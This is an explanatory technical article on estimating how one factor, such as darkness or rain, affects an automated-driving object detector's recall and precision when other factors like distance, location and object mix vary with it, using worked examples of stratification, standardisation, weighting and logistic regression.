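# Measuring a perception system's sensitivity to one input factor when several factors vary together

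## Why does a lower score at night or in rain not measure the effect of darkness or rain?

A perception system is software that turns signals from cameras, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. Its detector finds and locates objects such as cars and pedestrians. Developers test detectors on recorded drives in which human annotators have marked the objects, and they often report separate results for day and night and for dry and wet conditions. The night score tends to be lower, in some tests by more than half. Darkness may not account for the whole drop, because night recordings differ from day recordings in much more than the light, and each of these differences can change the score.

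### How a detector gets its score

For each image, a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) point out in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* that when blur, noise or fog changes the images, a detector with the same threshold finds a different share of the objects and produces a different number of false alarms.

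The evaluator then has to decide which boxes are correct. A common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box divided by the total area they cover. Becker and colleagues accept a match at an IoU of 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the same size but 3 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 37 pixels wide and the union 43, so the IoU is 0.86. A distant pedestrian may be only 8 pixels wide. The same 3-pixel error then leaves an overlap of 5 and a union of 11, so the IoU is 0.45 and the evaluator records a miss. Partly for this reason, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the driving dataset of that name, replaces IoU with a rule that counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's centre on the ground.

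Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) reports both for pedestrians in nuScenes. The camera-based detector FCOS3D had a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.69, while the LiDAR-based TransFusion-L had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.82. Recall and precision both depend on the detector's confidence threshold, so researchers vary the threshold across its range, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. That area is the average precision (AP), and its mean over object classes is the mAP.

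AP also depends on how many objects there are to find. With recall R, N real objects and F false alarms, precision is

RN / (RN + F),

as Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *ICON2*, a paper on confounding in driving data, write it out. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the objects and raises 100 false alarms on each of two recordings. If the first recording contains 1,000 objects, precision is 800/900, or 0.89. If the second contains 200, precision is 160/260, or 0.62. The detector is no worse at finding things in the second recording. The street was emptier. Sudhakar and colleagues correct for this by putting the same N into the formula for every group they compare, which a comparison of plain AP scores leaves out.

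### Factors, and how they relate

An input factor is a property of the scene, the object or the sensor that can affect performance, such as light, rain, distance or occlusion (how much of the object something else hides). Kuznietsov and colleagues compiled more than twenty factors for pedestrians in nuScenes, including the month of the recording and the pedestrian's posture. A setting is one combination of factor values, such as night, dry, far and unoccluded. Ten factors with two levels each already make 1,024 settings. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the developer specifies that the system may operate, such as daylight on urban roads without snow.

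Rain harms a detector's performance partly by leaving droplets on the lens, which blur the image. The droplets are a mediator, a variable through which the factor under study acts, so an estimate of rain's effect should include the harm they do. If the wet drives happened to use the motorway and the dry ones the town centre, road type is a confounder. It affects performance and differs between wet and dry drives, but the rain did not cause it, so the estimate should exclude the effect of road type.

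Real labels can blur this distinction. Caesar and colleagues explain that nuScenes scenes are labeled as rainy if there are raindrops on the windshield, whether or not rain is falling. The label is named after the factor, rain, but it marks a mediator or something close to one. In their test, one camera-based detector scored 3% higher on scenes labeled as rainy than on the validation set as a whole.

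Factors can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of another. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared how often eight pedestrian detectors miss men and women. The detectors generally showed no significant difference by day, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often than men. Because the difference between men and women changed with the time of day, a single number can't describe the effect of darkness or the effect of gender on these detectors.

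### Why darkness rarely comes alone

In test drives, the factors vary together. A winter shift that ends at six in the evening includes some darkness, along with wet roads, low sun and people in heavy coats. Late at night, the pavements are emptier and traffic moves faster. A team that wants night footage sends a car out on particular evenings and routes, in whatever weather there is. Someone then decides which minutes are worth the cost of annotation.

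nuScenes is a good case to look at because its makers documented these decisions. Caesar and colleagues drove in Boston and Singapore on routes that they had chosen for variety. They kept 15 hours of driving and picked out, by hand, 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each, with busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers and rare vehicles. They also took some scenes for the sake of varied weather and lighting. A quiet street could thus get in because it was dark, while a quiet street at noon had less to recommend it. That may be one reason why, as they note, the night scenes contain very few objects.

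Lighting also varies with location. Holland Village, a district of Singapore, supplies 10% of the annotated frames. *PreSight* (2024), which re-splits the dataset by district, counts 99 night scenes, 32 of them from one part of Holland Village. The district therefore supplies at least 32% of the night scenes, so anything peculiar to its streets also affects the night score.

The mix of object classes also changes at night. According to *See through the Dark* (2025), only 15 of the 150 scenes in the nuScenes validation set are at night, which is five minutes of driving. *RICCARDO* (2025) evaluates its detector at night on the 7 object categories that appear in those scenes, while the full benchmark has 10. Since mAP is a mean over classes, the night score depends heavily on how the other three are handled. The nuScenes rules set a class's AP to zero if the detector reaches no usable point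 on the precision-recall curve, which is always the case for a class without objects. Three zeros among ten classes could lower the night average by roughly 30% even if darkness had no effect. Leaving classes out can instead raise the score. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, drops buses, motorcycles and pedestrians from its night results because it has too few annotations of them. It acknowledges that this inflates the night totals, since the remaining classes are larger and easier to detect.

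Caesar and colleagues reported that mAP at night was 55% and 58% lower than on the whole nuScenes validation set for two camera-based detectors, and 36% lower for PointPillars, which uses only LiDAR. The PointPillars drop is surprising because a LiDAR emits its own light and hardly needs the sun. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) paired day and night measurements of cars and SUVs at nearly the same position, within 15 cm, and found that the median number of laser points on the vehicle differed by no more than about 4%. It used roadside sensors and unobstructed vehicles, which is a much simpler situation than city traffic. Still, in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021), PointPillars scored about 3% *higher* on night scenes. Much of the 36% drop probably comes from what the nuScenes night scenes contain and how annotators could label them, and little from darkness itself.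 These factors must also account for some of the drop for the camera-based detectors, but nobody can tell from the scores how much.

The camera results in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* vary in a similar way. The mAP of one detector, YOLOv3, fell at night by 32 points on A\*3D, 25 on nuScenes and 14 on Waymo. The datasets differ in their cameras and streets, so it would be odd to call any one of these drops the detector's sensitivity to darkness.

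### How a 5-point loss and a 10-point loss become 26 points

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 by night. The day drives went through a town centre, where most pedestrians were near the car. The night drives followed a main road, where most were far away.

| | Near pedestrians | Found (recall) | Far pedestrians | Found (recall) | All found | Overall recall |
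|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 760 (0.95) | 200 | 120 (0.60) | 880 | 0.88 |
| Night | 300 | 270 (0.90) | 700 | 350 (0.50) | 620 | 0.62 |

The raw gap, the difference in performance with nothing else held equal, is 0.88 − 0.62, or 26 points. But at night the score falls by only 5 points for near pedestrians and 10 for far ones. Any average of those two drops lies between 5 and 10 points, so darkness alone can't account for the 26-point gap.

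The rest comes from the changed mix. Overall recall is a weighted mean of the recall in the two distance groups:

- Day: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88
- Night: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62

Between the two lines both the recalls and the weights change. Now keep the daytime recalls and change only the weights. The result is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705. A detector that worked exactly as well in the dark as in daylight would still fall from 0.88 to 0.705 on these recordings, because distant pedestrians are harder to find in any light. That is 17.5 points, two thirds of the raw gap, and darkness has no part in it. (How to combine the losses of 5 and 10 points into one adjusted gap depends on the weights one chooses, and there is more than one sensible choice.)

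Distance is a confounder here because the route, not the darkness, put the pedestrians far away. Darkness and distance also interact in this example, since darkness reduces recall twice as much at long range as at short range.

The recall of 0.62 is still correct for that road at night, and it is useful to an operator who plans to drive there at night in the same traffic. It does not apply to other roads, and it does not show how much of the shortfall better lighting would remove.

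### A zero gap can hide a real effect

If the recalls in the table stayed the same but the night drives took place in a pedestrian zone, with 950 people near the car and 50 far away, overall recall at night would be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88. This equals the daytime figure, even though darkness makes pedestrians harder to find at either distance. If fewer than 50 of the 1,000 pedestrians were far away, the night score would be higher than the day score. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

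*EviScope* (2026) breaks down the results of a camera-and-radar detector on TruckScenes, a driving dataset that tags its scenes by weather and lighting. Frames tagged "dark" score lower overall than "illuminated" ones (21.9 vs. 29.4 mAP), but higher for objects 50 to 100 m away (22.6 vs. 17.3). Overcast frames also score higher than clear ones (28.8 vs. 24.8). Darkness itself is unlikely to improve detection at 50 to 100 m. There are only 360 dark frames, so chance may play a part. Scene type may also contribute, because highway frames score 28.0 and city frames 12.4, and *EviScope* cautions that the tags are not independent of scene type. The rain frames, for example, come from a different mix of routes.

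The influence of other factors is harder to notice when the day and night scores are nearly equal than when the night score is higher, because near-equal scores suggest that darkness does no harm. On BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, Sudhakar and colleagues found a car AP of 53.2 by day and 45.7 by night, but a pedestrian AP of 33.3 by day and 33.7 by night. We can't tell from these scores whether darkness really did this detector no harm with pedestrians, or whether the pedestrians in the night images were larger or less often hidden, which made up for the dark.

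Labels can also hide an effect. Caesar and colleagues mention that poorly visible objects are harder to annotate. If a pedestrian is so dim that the annotator misses her too, she isn't counted as a real object, and the detector's failure to find her doesn't lower its recall.

### What goes wrong in practice

In the table, the detector misses 380 pedestrians at night, 350 of them far away, and 120 by day, 80 of them far away. A team that attributes the night misses to darkness will collect more night footage. If that footage comes from the town centre, it will mostly show near pedestrians, whom the detector already finds nine times out of ten. The team would do better to collect footage of distant pedestrians at any hour, or to buy a camera with higher resolution. Sudhakar and colleagues, who studied detection across richer and poorer neighbourhoods, warn that developers may make the same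 mistake by gathering more images from one area when the problem is how they recorded there.

The error is more dangerous in a safety assurance case, a documented argument that a system meets its safety claims, with the evidence and assumptions laid out for an auditor. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) argues that the robustness of a whole system is too broad to measure, and that assessment becomes feasible once developers define robustness against specific conditions. For a driverless train, these would include fog and heavy rain. A raw gap in scores labelled "night" or "rain" looks like evidence about one such condition, but several other conditions changed along with it.

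Suppose the developer in the example attributes the 26-point gap to darkness, restricts the ODD to daylight and cites a recall of 0.88 in the safety case. On the main road at noon, where 700 of every 1,000 pedestrians are far away, the vehicle's recall is 0.705. If the developer had instead run the night test in the pedestrian zone, seen no gap and cleared the vehicle for night driving, it would miss half of the distant pedestrians on the main road after dark.

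## What quantity does "sensitivity to one factor" name?

Engineers use the word "sensitivity" for several different quantities. In the day-and-night example, they could defend 26 points, 10 points, 8.5 points, 6 points or 4% as the detector's sensitivity to darkness.

Let x = 0 stand for day and x = 1 for night, and let z stand for the setting of the other factors, such as near or far. Then r(x, z) is the recall for a given x and z, and w(z) is the share of pedestrians in setting z, written w₀ for the day recordings and w₁ for the night recordings. The value of a mediator, such as the state of the lens, is m. The expression do(x) means setting the factor to x, rather than selecting recordings in which it was already x. All differences are losses in recall, so a positive number means the detector does worse at night.

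| Quantity | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Σ w₀(z) r(0, z) − Σ w₁(z) r(1, z) | How much lower is the score in the night recordings? |
| Effect at a fixed setting | r(0, z) − r(1, z) | What does darkness cost for, say, far pedestrians? |
| Adjusted gap | Σ w(z) [r(0, z) − r(1, z)] | What does it cost on average, for a stated mix of settings? |
| Total effect | recall under do(0) − recall under do(1) | What would change if only this factor changed, along with everything it causes? |
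| Controlled direct effect | recall under do(0, m) − recall under do(1, m) | What would change if the mediator stayed at m? |
| Local slope | ∂r/∂x at one point (x, z) | What does a small change cost, starting from here? |
| Share of variance | Var(mean recall at each x) / Var(recall) | How much of the variation in recall goes with this factor? |
| Worst-case sensitivity | largest value of r(0, z) − r(1, z) over the permitted z | How much can darkness cost at most? |

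### An adjusted gap needs a stated mix

Darkness lowers the detector's recall by 5 points for near pedestrians and 10 for far ones. An adjusted gap averages these two losses, using the same near and far weights for day and night. With the day mix, in which 80% of pedestrians are near the car, the gap is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. With an equal mix it is 7.5, and with the night mix, in which 30% are near, it is 8.5. None of these is more correct than the others. A shuttle operator in the town centre would want the 6-point figure, and an operator on the main road would want the 8.5. But if one supplier reports 6 points and another 8.5, and neither gives the mix, a buyer can't tell whether the detectors differ.

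The choice of mix also affects how much of the raw 26-point gap is attributed to the change in mix. Using the night mix gives an adjusted gap of 8.5 points and leaves 17.5 for the change in mix, while using the day mix gives 6 and leaves 20. The two splits differ because the drop with distance is larger at night (40 points) than by day (35). If darkness caused the same drop in points at every distance, all mixes would give the same adjusted gap.

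### When an adjusted gap is an effect

An adjusted gap is calculated from recorded data, and it equals the factor's total effect only if the analyst has adjusted for the right variables. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales, which rise and fall with violent crime because both increase in hot weather. Days with low sales tend to have less crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime.

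Their adjustment formula connects the two kinds of statement. For a detector it reads

P(found | do(x)) = Σ_z P(found | x, z) P(z).

Suppose someone could switch off the daylight on every drive in the dataset. The pedestrians would stay at the same distances, so the distribution of distances, P(z), would not change, and neither would the detector's recall in each combination of light and distance. The analyst can therefore weight the recall at each distance by how common that distance is in the whole dataset. In the example, 1,100 of the 2,000 pedestrians are near, so recall is 0.7925 under do(day) and 0.72 under do(night), a loss of 7.25 points. The 55% share of near pedestrians is an arbitrary result of the test plan, so a developer interested in a particular road should use that road's mix of distances for P(z).

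What belongs in z depends on what causes what. Here is a simple diagram for rain, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
location ───→ distance ───────┐
   │                          ↓
   │                      detection
   ↓                        ↑   ↑
  rain ───→ lens droplets ──┘   │
   └────────────────────────────┘
```

Location has an arrow to rain because some test sites are wetter than others. This creates a "back-door" path from rain to detection, which runs backwards from rain to location and then forwards through distance. Because of this path, rain and missed pedestrians would be correlated in the recordings even if rain did not impair detection.

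*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) gives the two conditions, together known as the back-door criterion, under which the adjustment formula is valid. No variable in z may be a consequence of the factor under study, and the variables in z must together block every path that starts with an arrow into that factor. In the diagram, adjusting for either distance or location blocks the only such path. It also notes that an analyst can try various sets and pick one that is easy to measure. Getting the location from GPS takes almost no effort, while somebody has to measure or annotate each pedestrian's distance.

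The arrows are assumptions, and a small change to them can change which variable the analyst should adjust for. If one district has cluttered shopfronts that cause detection errors at any distance, the diagram also needs an arrow directly from location to detection. Adjusting for distance is then no longer enough, though adjusting for location still is. If the objects are cars and drivers leave longer gaps in the rain, distance is partly a consequence of rain, and the analyst should again adjust for location instead.

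*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) goes through many such cases. Adjusting for a consequence of the outcome also introduces bias. How hard the test car braked is such a consequence, because the car brakes for the pedestrians it has found. A factor that affects detection but has no connection with rain, perhaps the colour of people's coats, does no harm in z and can make the estimate more precise.

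### Total and direct effects

Rain acts on detection directly, through streaks and low contrast, and indirectly through droplets on the lens. Suppose a developer has dealt with the confounders and finds the following recalls:

| | Clean lens | Droplets on lens | Share seen through droplets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.70 | 10% | 0.88 |
| Rain | 0.84 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.72 |

The total effect of rain is 0.88 − 0.72, or 16 points. An operator deciding whether to run the vehicles on wet days with their current cameras needs this number.

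Now suppose an analyst treats droplets as one more confounder and adjusts for them. Rain lowers performance by 6 points when the lens is clean and by 10 when it is wet, so the adjusted gap lies between 6 and 10. This adjustment removes most of the harm that rain does by wetting the lens, and the analyst would report what remains as "the effect of rain". Cinelli and colleagues class a mediator like this as a bad control, along with any variable it affects, such as a dirty-lens warning in the vehicle's log. *The Effects of Interventions* describes the same error in a drug study, where the analyst adjusts for blood pressure at the end of the treatment although the drug works partly by changing it. An analyst measuring the effect of darkness could make the same mistake by adjusting for image noise or exposure time.

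Sometimes the direct effect is the quantity we want. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes it as "the sensitivity of Y to changes in X" with all other factors held fixed. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect determines whether it helps patients with their present habits, but to decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin, doctors need to know the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

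The controlled direct effect with a clean lens is the relevant quantity for a developer considering buying a lens-cleaning system. A perfect cleaner would raise recall in rain from 0.72 to 0.84, but recall would still be 6 points lower than with a clean lens in dry weather.

A cheaper hood might keep the rain off the lens but not the splashes that also reach it in dry weather. Pearl's natural direct effect covers this case. It is the effect of changing the factor while the mediator keeps the value it would have had without that change. Here the lens has droplets 10% of the time, as on dry days, so the natural direct effect of rain is a drop of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 points.

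*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), an information-theoretic paper with the same main title as Pearl's, defines the natural indirect effect as the change in outcome when the factor stays at its reference value but the mediator takes the value it would have under the factor's other value. In the example, the weather stays dry while the lens gets as wet as it would in rain. Recall falls from 0.88 to 0.80, so the indirect effect is 8 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 14.4 points, less than the total effect of 16, because droplets lower recall more in rain (24 points) than in dry weather (20). A developer who used the indirect effect to predict how much recall the hood would recover in rain would therefore get 8 points instead of the correct 9.6.

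Natural effects are hard to measure because, as Pearl notes, one would have to test the same group with and without the treatment. Nobody can record the same street at the same moment both wet and dry. The calculation from the table uses assumptions in place of that test. One is that no unrecorded factor influences both the lens and the detection, but driving speed could easily do so.

Rain can also do harm that no measure of detection picks up. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They warn against modelling rain and road friction independently, since rain both shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction delay of half a second needs about 21 m to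 stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, and about 26 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet one. If rain also cuts the detection distance from 40 m to 30 m, the perception system loses a quarter of its range, but the car's spare distance shrinks from about 19 m to 4 m.

### The worst case depends on the scale

Worst-case sensitivity in the running example is 10 points, for far pedestrians. Other ways of comparing the same recalls can put the worst case somewhere else:

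| Comparison of night with day | Near | Far | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of recall in points | 5 | 10 | Far |
| Loss as a share of daytime recall | 5% | 17% | Far |
| Ratio of miss rates | 2.0 | 1.25 | Near |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 0.67 | Near |

The detector misses 5% of near pedestrians by day and 10% at night, so darkness doubles the misses. For far pedestrians the miss rate rises from 40% to 50%, an increase of only a quarter. The odds of detection, meaning the number of pedestrians found for each one missed, fall from 19 to 9 for near pedestrians, an odds ratio of 0.47, and from 1.5 to 1 for far ones, an odds ratio of 0.67. An odds ratio further below 1 means a larger loss, so darkness has the larger effect on near pedestrians whether we compare odds or the relative rise in misses. In percentage points, the effect is larger for far pedestrians (10 points, against 5 for near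 ones), so the direction of the interaction between darkness and distance depends on the scale.

Pearl mentions ratios and proportional differences as alternatives to the plain difference, which he calls by far the most common measure. The plain difference, in percentage points, is the natural choice for counting harm. Out of 100 pedestrians, darkness adds 5 misses at short range and 10 at long range. The ratio of miss rates is more useful when a second sensor backs up the first. Suppose a radar misses 2% of near pedestrians, day or night, and its misses are independent of the camera's. Both sensors then miss the same near pedestrian 0.1% of the time by day and 0.2% at night. Darkness therefore doubles the whole system's miss rate at short range, as it does the camera's, and there is little time to correct a miss at that distance.

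Another drawback of odds ratios is that they don't average the way differences in percentage points do. With the combined mix of 55% near pedestrians, the adjusted recalls of 0.7925 and 0.72 give an odds ratio of 0.673. This is a weaker effect than at either distance (0.474 and 0.667), even though the mix of distances is now the same by day and by night. An odds ratio for the whole mix should therefore be reported with the odds ratio for each distance.

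Worst-case sensitivity also differs from worst-group performance. The lowest recall in the example is 0.50, for far pedestrians at night, and most of the shortfall compared with near pedestrians by day comes from distance. With two distances, the developer can read off both quantities, but with thousands of settings, they have to search for them.

### Slopes and shares of variance

Schubert, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model*, define sensitivity as a slope, the partial derivative of an output with respect to a parameter. This definition works for numerical factors such as light level in lux or distance in metres, but not for a category such as "night". To compare parameters with different units, they multiply the slope by the parameter's value and divide by the largest output they expect within the ODD.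 They studied a model of how a car moves, not a detector, but their results show how a single slope can mislead. During a simulated lane change, the model's summed sensitivity was almost constant at the higher values of road friction, then rose dramatically at 0.4 and below. A detector's recall could drop just as sharply somewhere between a lit street and an unlit one, and a slope measured at noon would not reveal it.

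Werling and colleagues use local slopes to tune quantities that the developer controls, such as thresholds. They use global methods, which consider the whole range of uncertain inputs, to find out where the risk comes from. In their worked example of a vehicle intruding into the lane, the car's own initial speed appeared to dominate the risk in scatter plots of simulated cases. They then used local analysis to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

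Global methods often express a factor's importance as a share of variance. In the running example, if day and night are equally common, near and far pedestrians are equally common, and light and distance are independent, the four settings are equally likely. Distance then accounts for 95.7% of the variance in recall, light for 3.8%, and their interaction for 0.4% (figures are rounded). Such shares are harder to define when the factors are correlated.

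Darkness doubles the misses at short range, so its 3.8% share does not show that it is harmless. The share also depends on how often the factor occurs. If one drive in ten is at night, darkness's share falls to 1.6%, even though the detector has not changed. Sudhakar and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking the variance of AP across a factor's levels and counting each level equally. That makes sense for comparing groups of people or neighbourhoods, but it does not estimate how much a rare condition matters in everyday driving.

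### Why average precision needs care

The calculations so far use recall, which is a simple average over real objects. AP also changes with the number of objects. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, faced this problem when comparing a detector's performance on large and small objects, or on people and cows. They replaced the real number of objects in the precision formula with a constant N, a method Sudhakar and colleagues later adopted. The normalised AP is the average of this normalised precision over the real objects, with zero for those the detector never finds. Hoiem and colleagues set N to 0.15 times the number of images, or 742.8, close to the average number of objects per class in their dataset of photographs.

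Normalising AP can reverse a ranking. The dataset contained 4,528 people and 244 cows. One detector had an AP of 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows, so people looked much easier to find. After normalisation, the APs were 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of images, which complicates comparisons between day and night recordings. If the night set has twice as many images as the day set, a detector that raises false alarms at the same rate per image will raise twice as many at night, and a common N will make it look worse there. The evaluator should either use equal numbers of images or scale the false alarm counts to the same number of images. Normalisation also does not correct for differences in distance or occlusion.

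AP cannot simply replace recall in the adjustment formula. A false alarm has no true distance because no pedestrian is there, so the evaluator has to assign it to "near" or "far" by the detector's own estimate, or count it against both groups. The AP for all pedestrians is also generally not a weighted mean of the APs for near and far ones. It is easier to adjust recall at a fixed confidence threshold and report the false alarms per image next to it.

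### Other uses of the word

In medical statistics, "sensitivity" means recall, so a doctor may take "high sensitivity at night" as good news. Some machine-learning researchers use the word for how much the outputs of several models, trained for the same task, differ on the same image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures this with an ensemble of detectors. The method needs no annotations and can help find difficult conditions. But if darkness makes every model miss the same pedestrian, the measured disagreement is zero even though the loss of recall is at its greatest.

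## How can one factor be isolated in data already recorded?

With data already recorded, a developer can compare pedestrians seen at night with pedestrians seen by day who were equally far away, equally hidden and on the same kind of road. Several statistical methods do this. They all require a record of the confounders and overlap, which means that every level of the studied factor occurs in the data with every relevant combination of the other factors. When the data don't meet these requirements, some of the methods give a wrong answer without warning.

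### Stratification and standardisation

To stratify, the analyst sorts the pedestrians into groups (strata) that share the same values of the other factors and compares day with night within each group. In the running example, the near and far pedestrians form two strata, with losses of 5 and 10 points. Standardisation averages these losses over a stated mix of strata, as the adjustment formula does.

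Coarse strata leave some confounding in place. Suppose "far" means anything beyond 30 m, and the far pedestrians were mostly at 35 m by day and at 60 m at night. Part of the 10-point loss would then still come from distance. Finer strata reduce this problem but soon leave too few pedestrians in each stratum. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 possible settings, so 2,000 pedestrians would average fewer than two per setting. Many settings would have none, because the factors vary together.

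An empty stratum is easy to see. If the day drives had no far pedestrians, the table would have a blank in place of their recall. The analyst could then report only the 5-point loss, and would have to say that it applies to near pedestrians. Some analysts narrow their data on purpose. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) excludes night scenes when it compares LiDAR detection in rain and clear weather, so that the lighting doesn't differ too.

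### Matching

In matching, the analyst looks for a day pedestrian with nearly the same distance, occlusion and road type as each pedestrian in the night recordings, then compares day and night recall across the pairs. The analyst can match distance to within, say, 2 m instead of grouping everyone beyond 30 m together.

In the running example, all 300 near pedestrians at night can be matched, but only 200 of the 700 far ones can, because the day drives contain only 200 far pedestrians. The matched data therefore have 300 near pairs and 200 far pairs, and the average loss is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Neither the day drives nor the night drives have this mix of 60% near pedestrians. Matching has removed half of the night pedestrians, all of them far away, and readers will not know this unless the analyst reports it. The analyst could instead use each far day pedestrian several times. This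 restores the night mix and its 8.5-point loss, but the 700 far pairs then contain only 200 different day pedestrians.

The analyst also has to choose what to match on. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a paper on separating weather effects from confounding factors in LiDAR detection, describes how the major datasets grade an object's difficulty. KITTI and A\*3D use its height in pixels and its occlusion, while Waymo uses the number of laser points on it. Matching on laser points would be a mistake in a study of rain, because droplets in the air and water on the road change what comes back to the sensor, which makes the point count a mediator. If a car in the rain has lost half its points, a car in dry weather with the same count will tend to be farther away or more hidden, so comparing the two will hide much of the harm that rain does.

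### Inverse-probability weighting

Weighting keeps all the pedestrians but counts some more than others. Each pedestrian's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a pedestrian at that distance was recorded in that light. Of the 900 far pedestrians, 200 are from day drives, so each of these counts 900/200 = 4.5 times.

| | Pedestrians | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
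| Day, near | 800 | 1.375 | 1,100 | 1,045 |
| Day, far | 200 | 4.5 | 900 | 540 |
| Night, near | 300 | 3.67 | 1,100 | 990 |
| Night, far | 700 | 1.29 | 900 | 450 |

After weighting, day and night have the same mix of distances. Recall is 1,585/2,000 = 0.7925 by day and 1,440/2,000 = 0.72 at night. The difference is 7.25 points, the same loss that the adjustment formula gave for the combined mix.

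With two strata, weighting has no advantage over standardisation. It becomes useful when there are many confounders, because the analyst can fit a model that uses them all to estimate the propensity score, which is the probability that a pedestrian comes from a night recording. If the model is wrong, the weights will not balance the groups, but the analyst can check this by comparing the weighted distances, occlusions and road types in the two groups.

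Thin overlap makes some weights very large. If only 5 of the 900 far pedestrians came from day drives, each would count 180 times, and finding or missing one of them would move the daytime recall by 9 points. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 24 for the 805 daytime pedestrians, meaning they would carry about as much information as 24 with equal weights. Many analysts cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the confounding.

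### Logistic regression with a random effect per sequence

A regression describes all the settings with one equation. For recall, the usual choice is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that the detector finds a pedestrian:

log odds = β₀ + β₁·night + β₂·far + β₃·night·far + u

"Night" and "far" are 1 if they apply and 0 otherwise. In the running example, leaving u aside, β₀ = 2.94, β₁ = −0.75, β₂ = −2.54 and β₃ = 0.34. The odds ratio for night is exp(β₁) = 0.47 for near pedestrians, and β₃ lets the ratio differ for far ones.

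The term u is a random effect with one value for each recorded sequence, and the model assumes these values come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Pedestrians in one sequence share a street, a lens and weather conditions, and the same pedestrian may appear in dozens of frames. Without u, the software would treat 40 frames of one man at a bus stop as 40 different pedestrians and greatly overstate the certainty of its estimates.

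The random effect does not remove confounding between sequences. Each 20-second sequence is recorded entirely by day or entirely at night. If the night sequences come from harder streets, their values of u should be lower on average. The model gives u the same mean by day and at night, so the estimated effect of darkness includes the difference between streets. Replacing the random effect with a freely fitted constant for each sequence would not help, because those constants would also absorb the effect of darkness. Such constants do work for distance, because the analyst can compare near and far pedestrians within the same sequence.

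The random effect also changes what the predictions mean. If u has a standard deviation of 1.5 and recall is 0.90 in a typical sequence, recall averages only about 0.84 over all sequences, because it falls further in hard sequences than it rises in easy ones. The analyst should average over sequences before reporting recall.

Regression can be dangerous because it gives estimates even for settings with no data. Suppose again that the day drives have no far pedestrians. The data can't determine β₃, so the analyst drops it. The model then assumes that darkness has the same odds ratio at every distance, and it calculates a daytime recall of 0.68 for far pedestrians from their nighttime recall of 0.50. The reported loss is therefore 18 points, although the true loss is 10. Nothing in the output indicates that the daytime figure for far pedestrians has no data behind it.

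Near-collinear factors, which almost always change together, cause a milder form of this problem. Suppose 975 of the 1,000 day pedestrians are near and 975 of the 1,000 night pedestrians are far, so that darkness and distance have a correlation of 0.95. In a linear model, the variance of the estimated effect of darkness is then about ten times what it would be with uncorrelated factors (1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3). Almost all the information about darkness alone comes from the 25 far pedestrians by day and the 25 near ones at night. In this case, the output does contain a warning, which is a very wide confidence interval.

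### Wrong and coarse labels

All these methods assume that the labels are correct. *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) reports that some day images in BDD100K are labeled "night" and vice versa, so the researchers had to inspect the images by eye.

Errors in recording the studied factor usually make its effect look smaller. If the day and night labels in the running example were wrong for a random 10% of pedestrians, each group would contain some pedestrians who belong in the other. The measured loss would then shrink from 5 points to 3.7 for near pedestrians and from 10 to 6.9 for far ones.

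An error in a confounder can do more harm. If the near and far labels were wrong for 10% instead, the losses would grow to 12.3 and 19.0 points. The group labelled "near" would contain 70 far pedestrians out of 340 at night, but only 20 out of 740 by day, so distance would still differ between day and night within that group. Even after adjusting for distance, the gap for the combined mix would be 15.4 points, about twice the true effect of 7.25.

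Coarse labels also make it hard to isolate one factor. BDD100K has a single weather label for each image, and an analyst can't tell from "rainy" whether the road is wet or the windshield is clear. *Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* adds 11 attributes to about 80,000 of the images, including separate ones for precipitation, illumination and whether the windshield is clear. With these, an analyst could study rain without mistaking a dirty windshield for bad weather, and could estimate how much of the performance loss in rain is associated with an obscured view.

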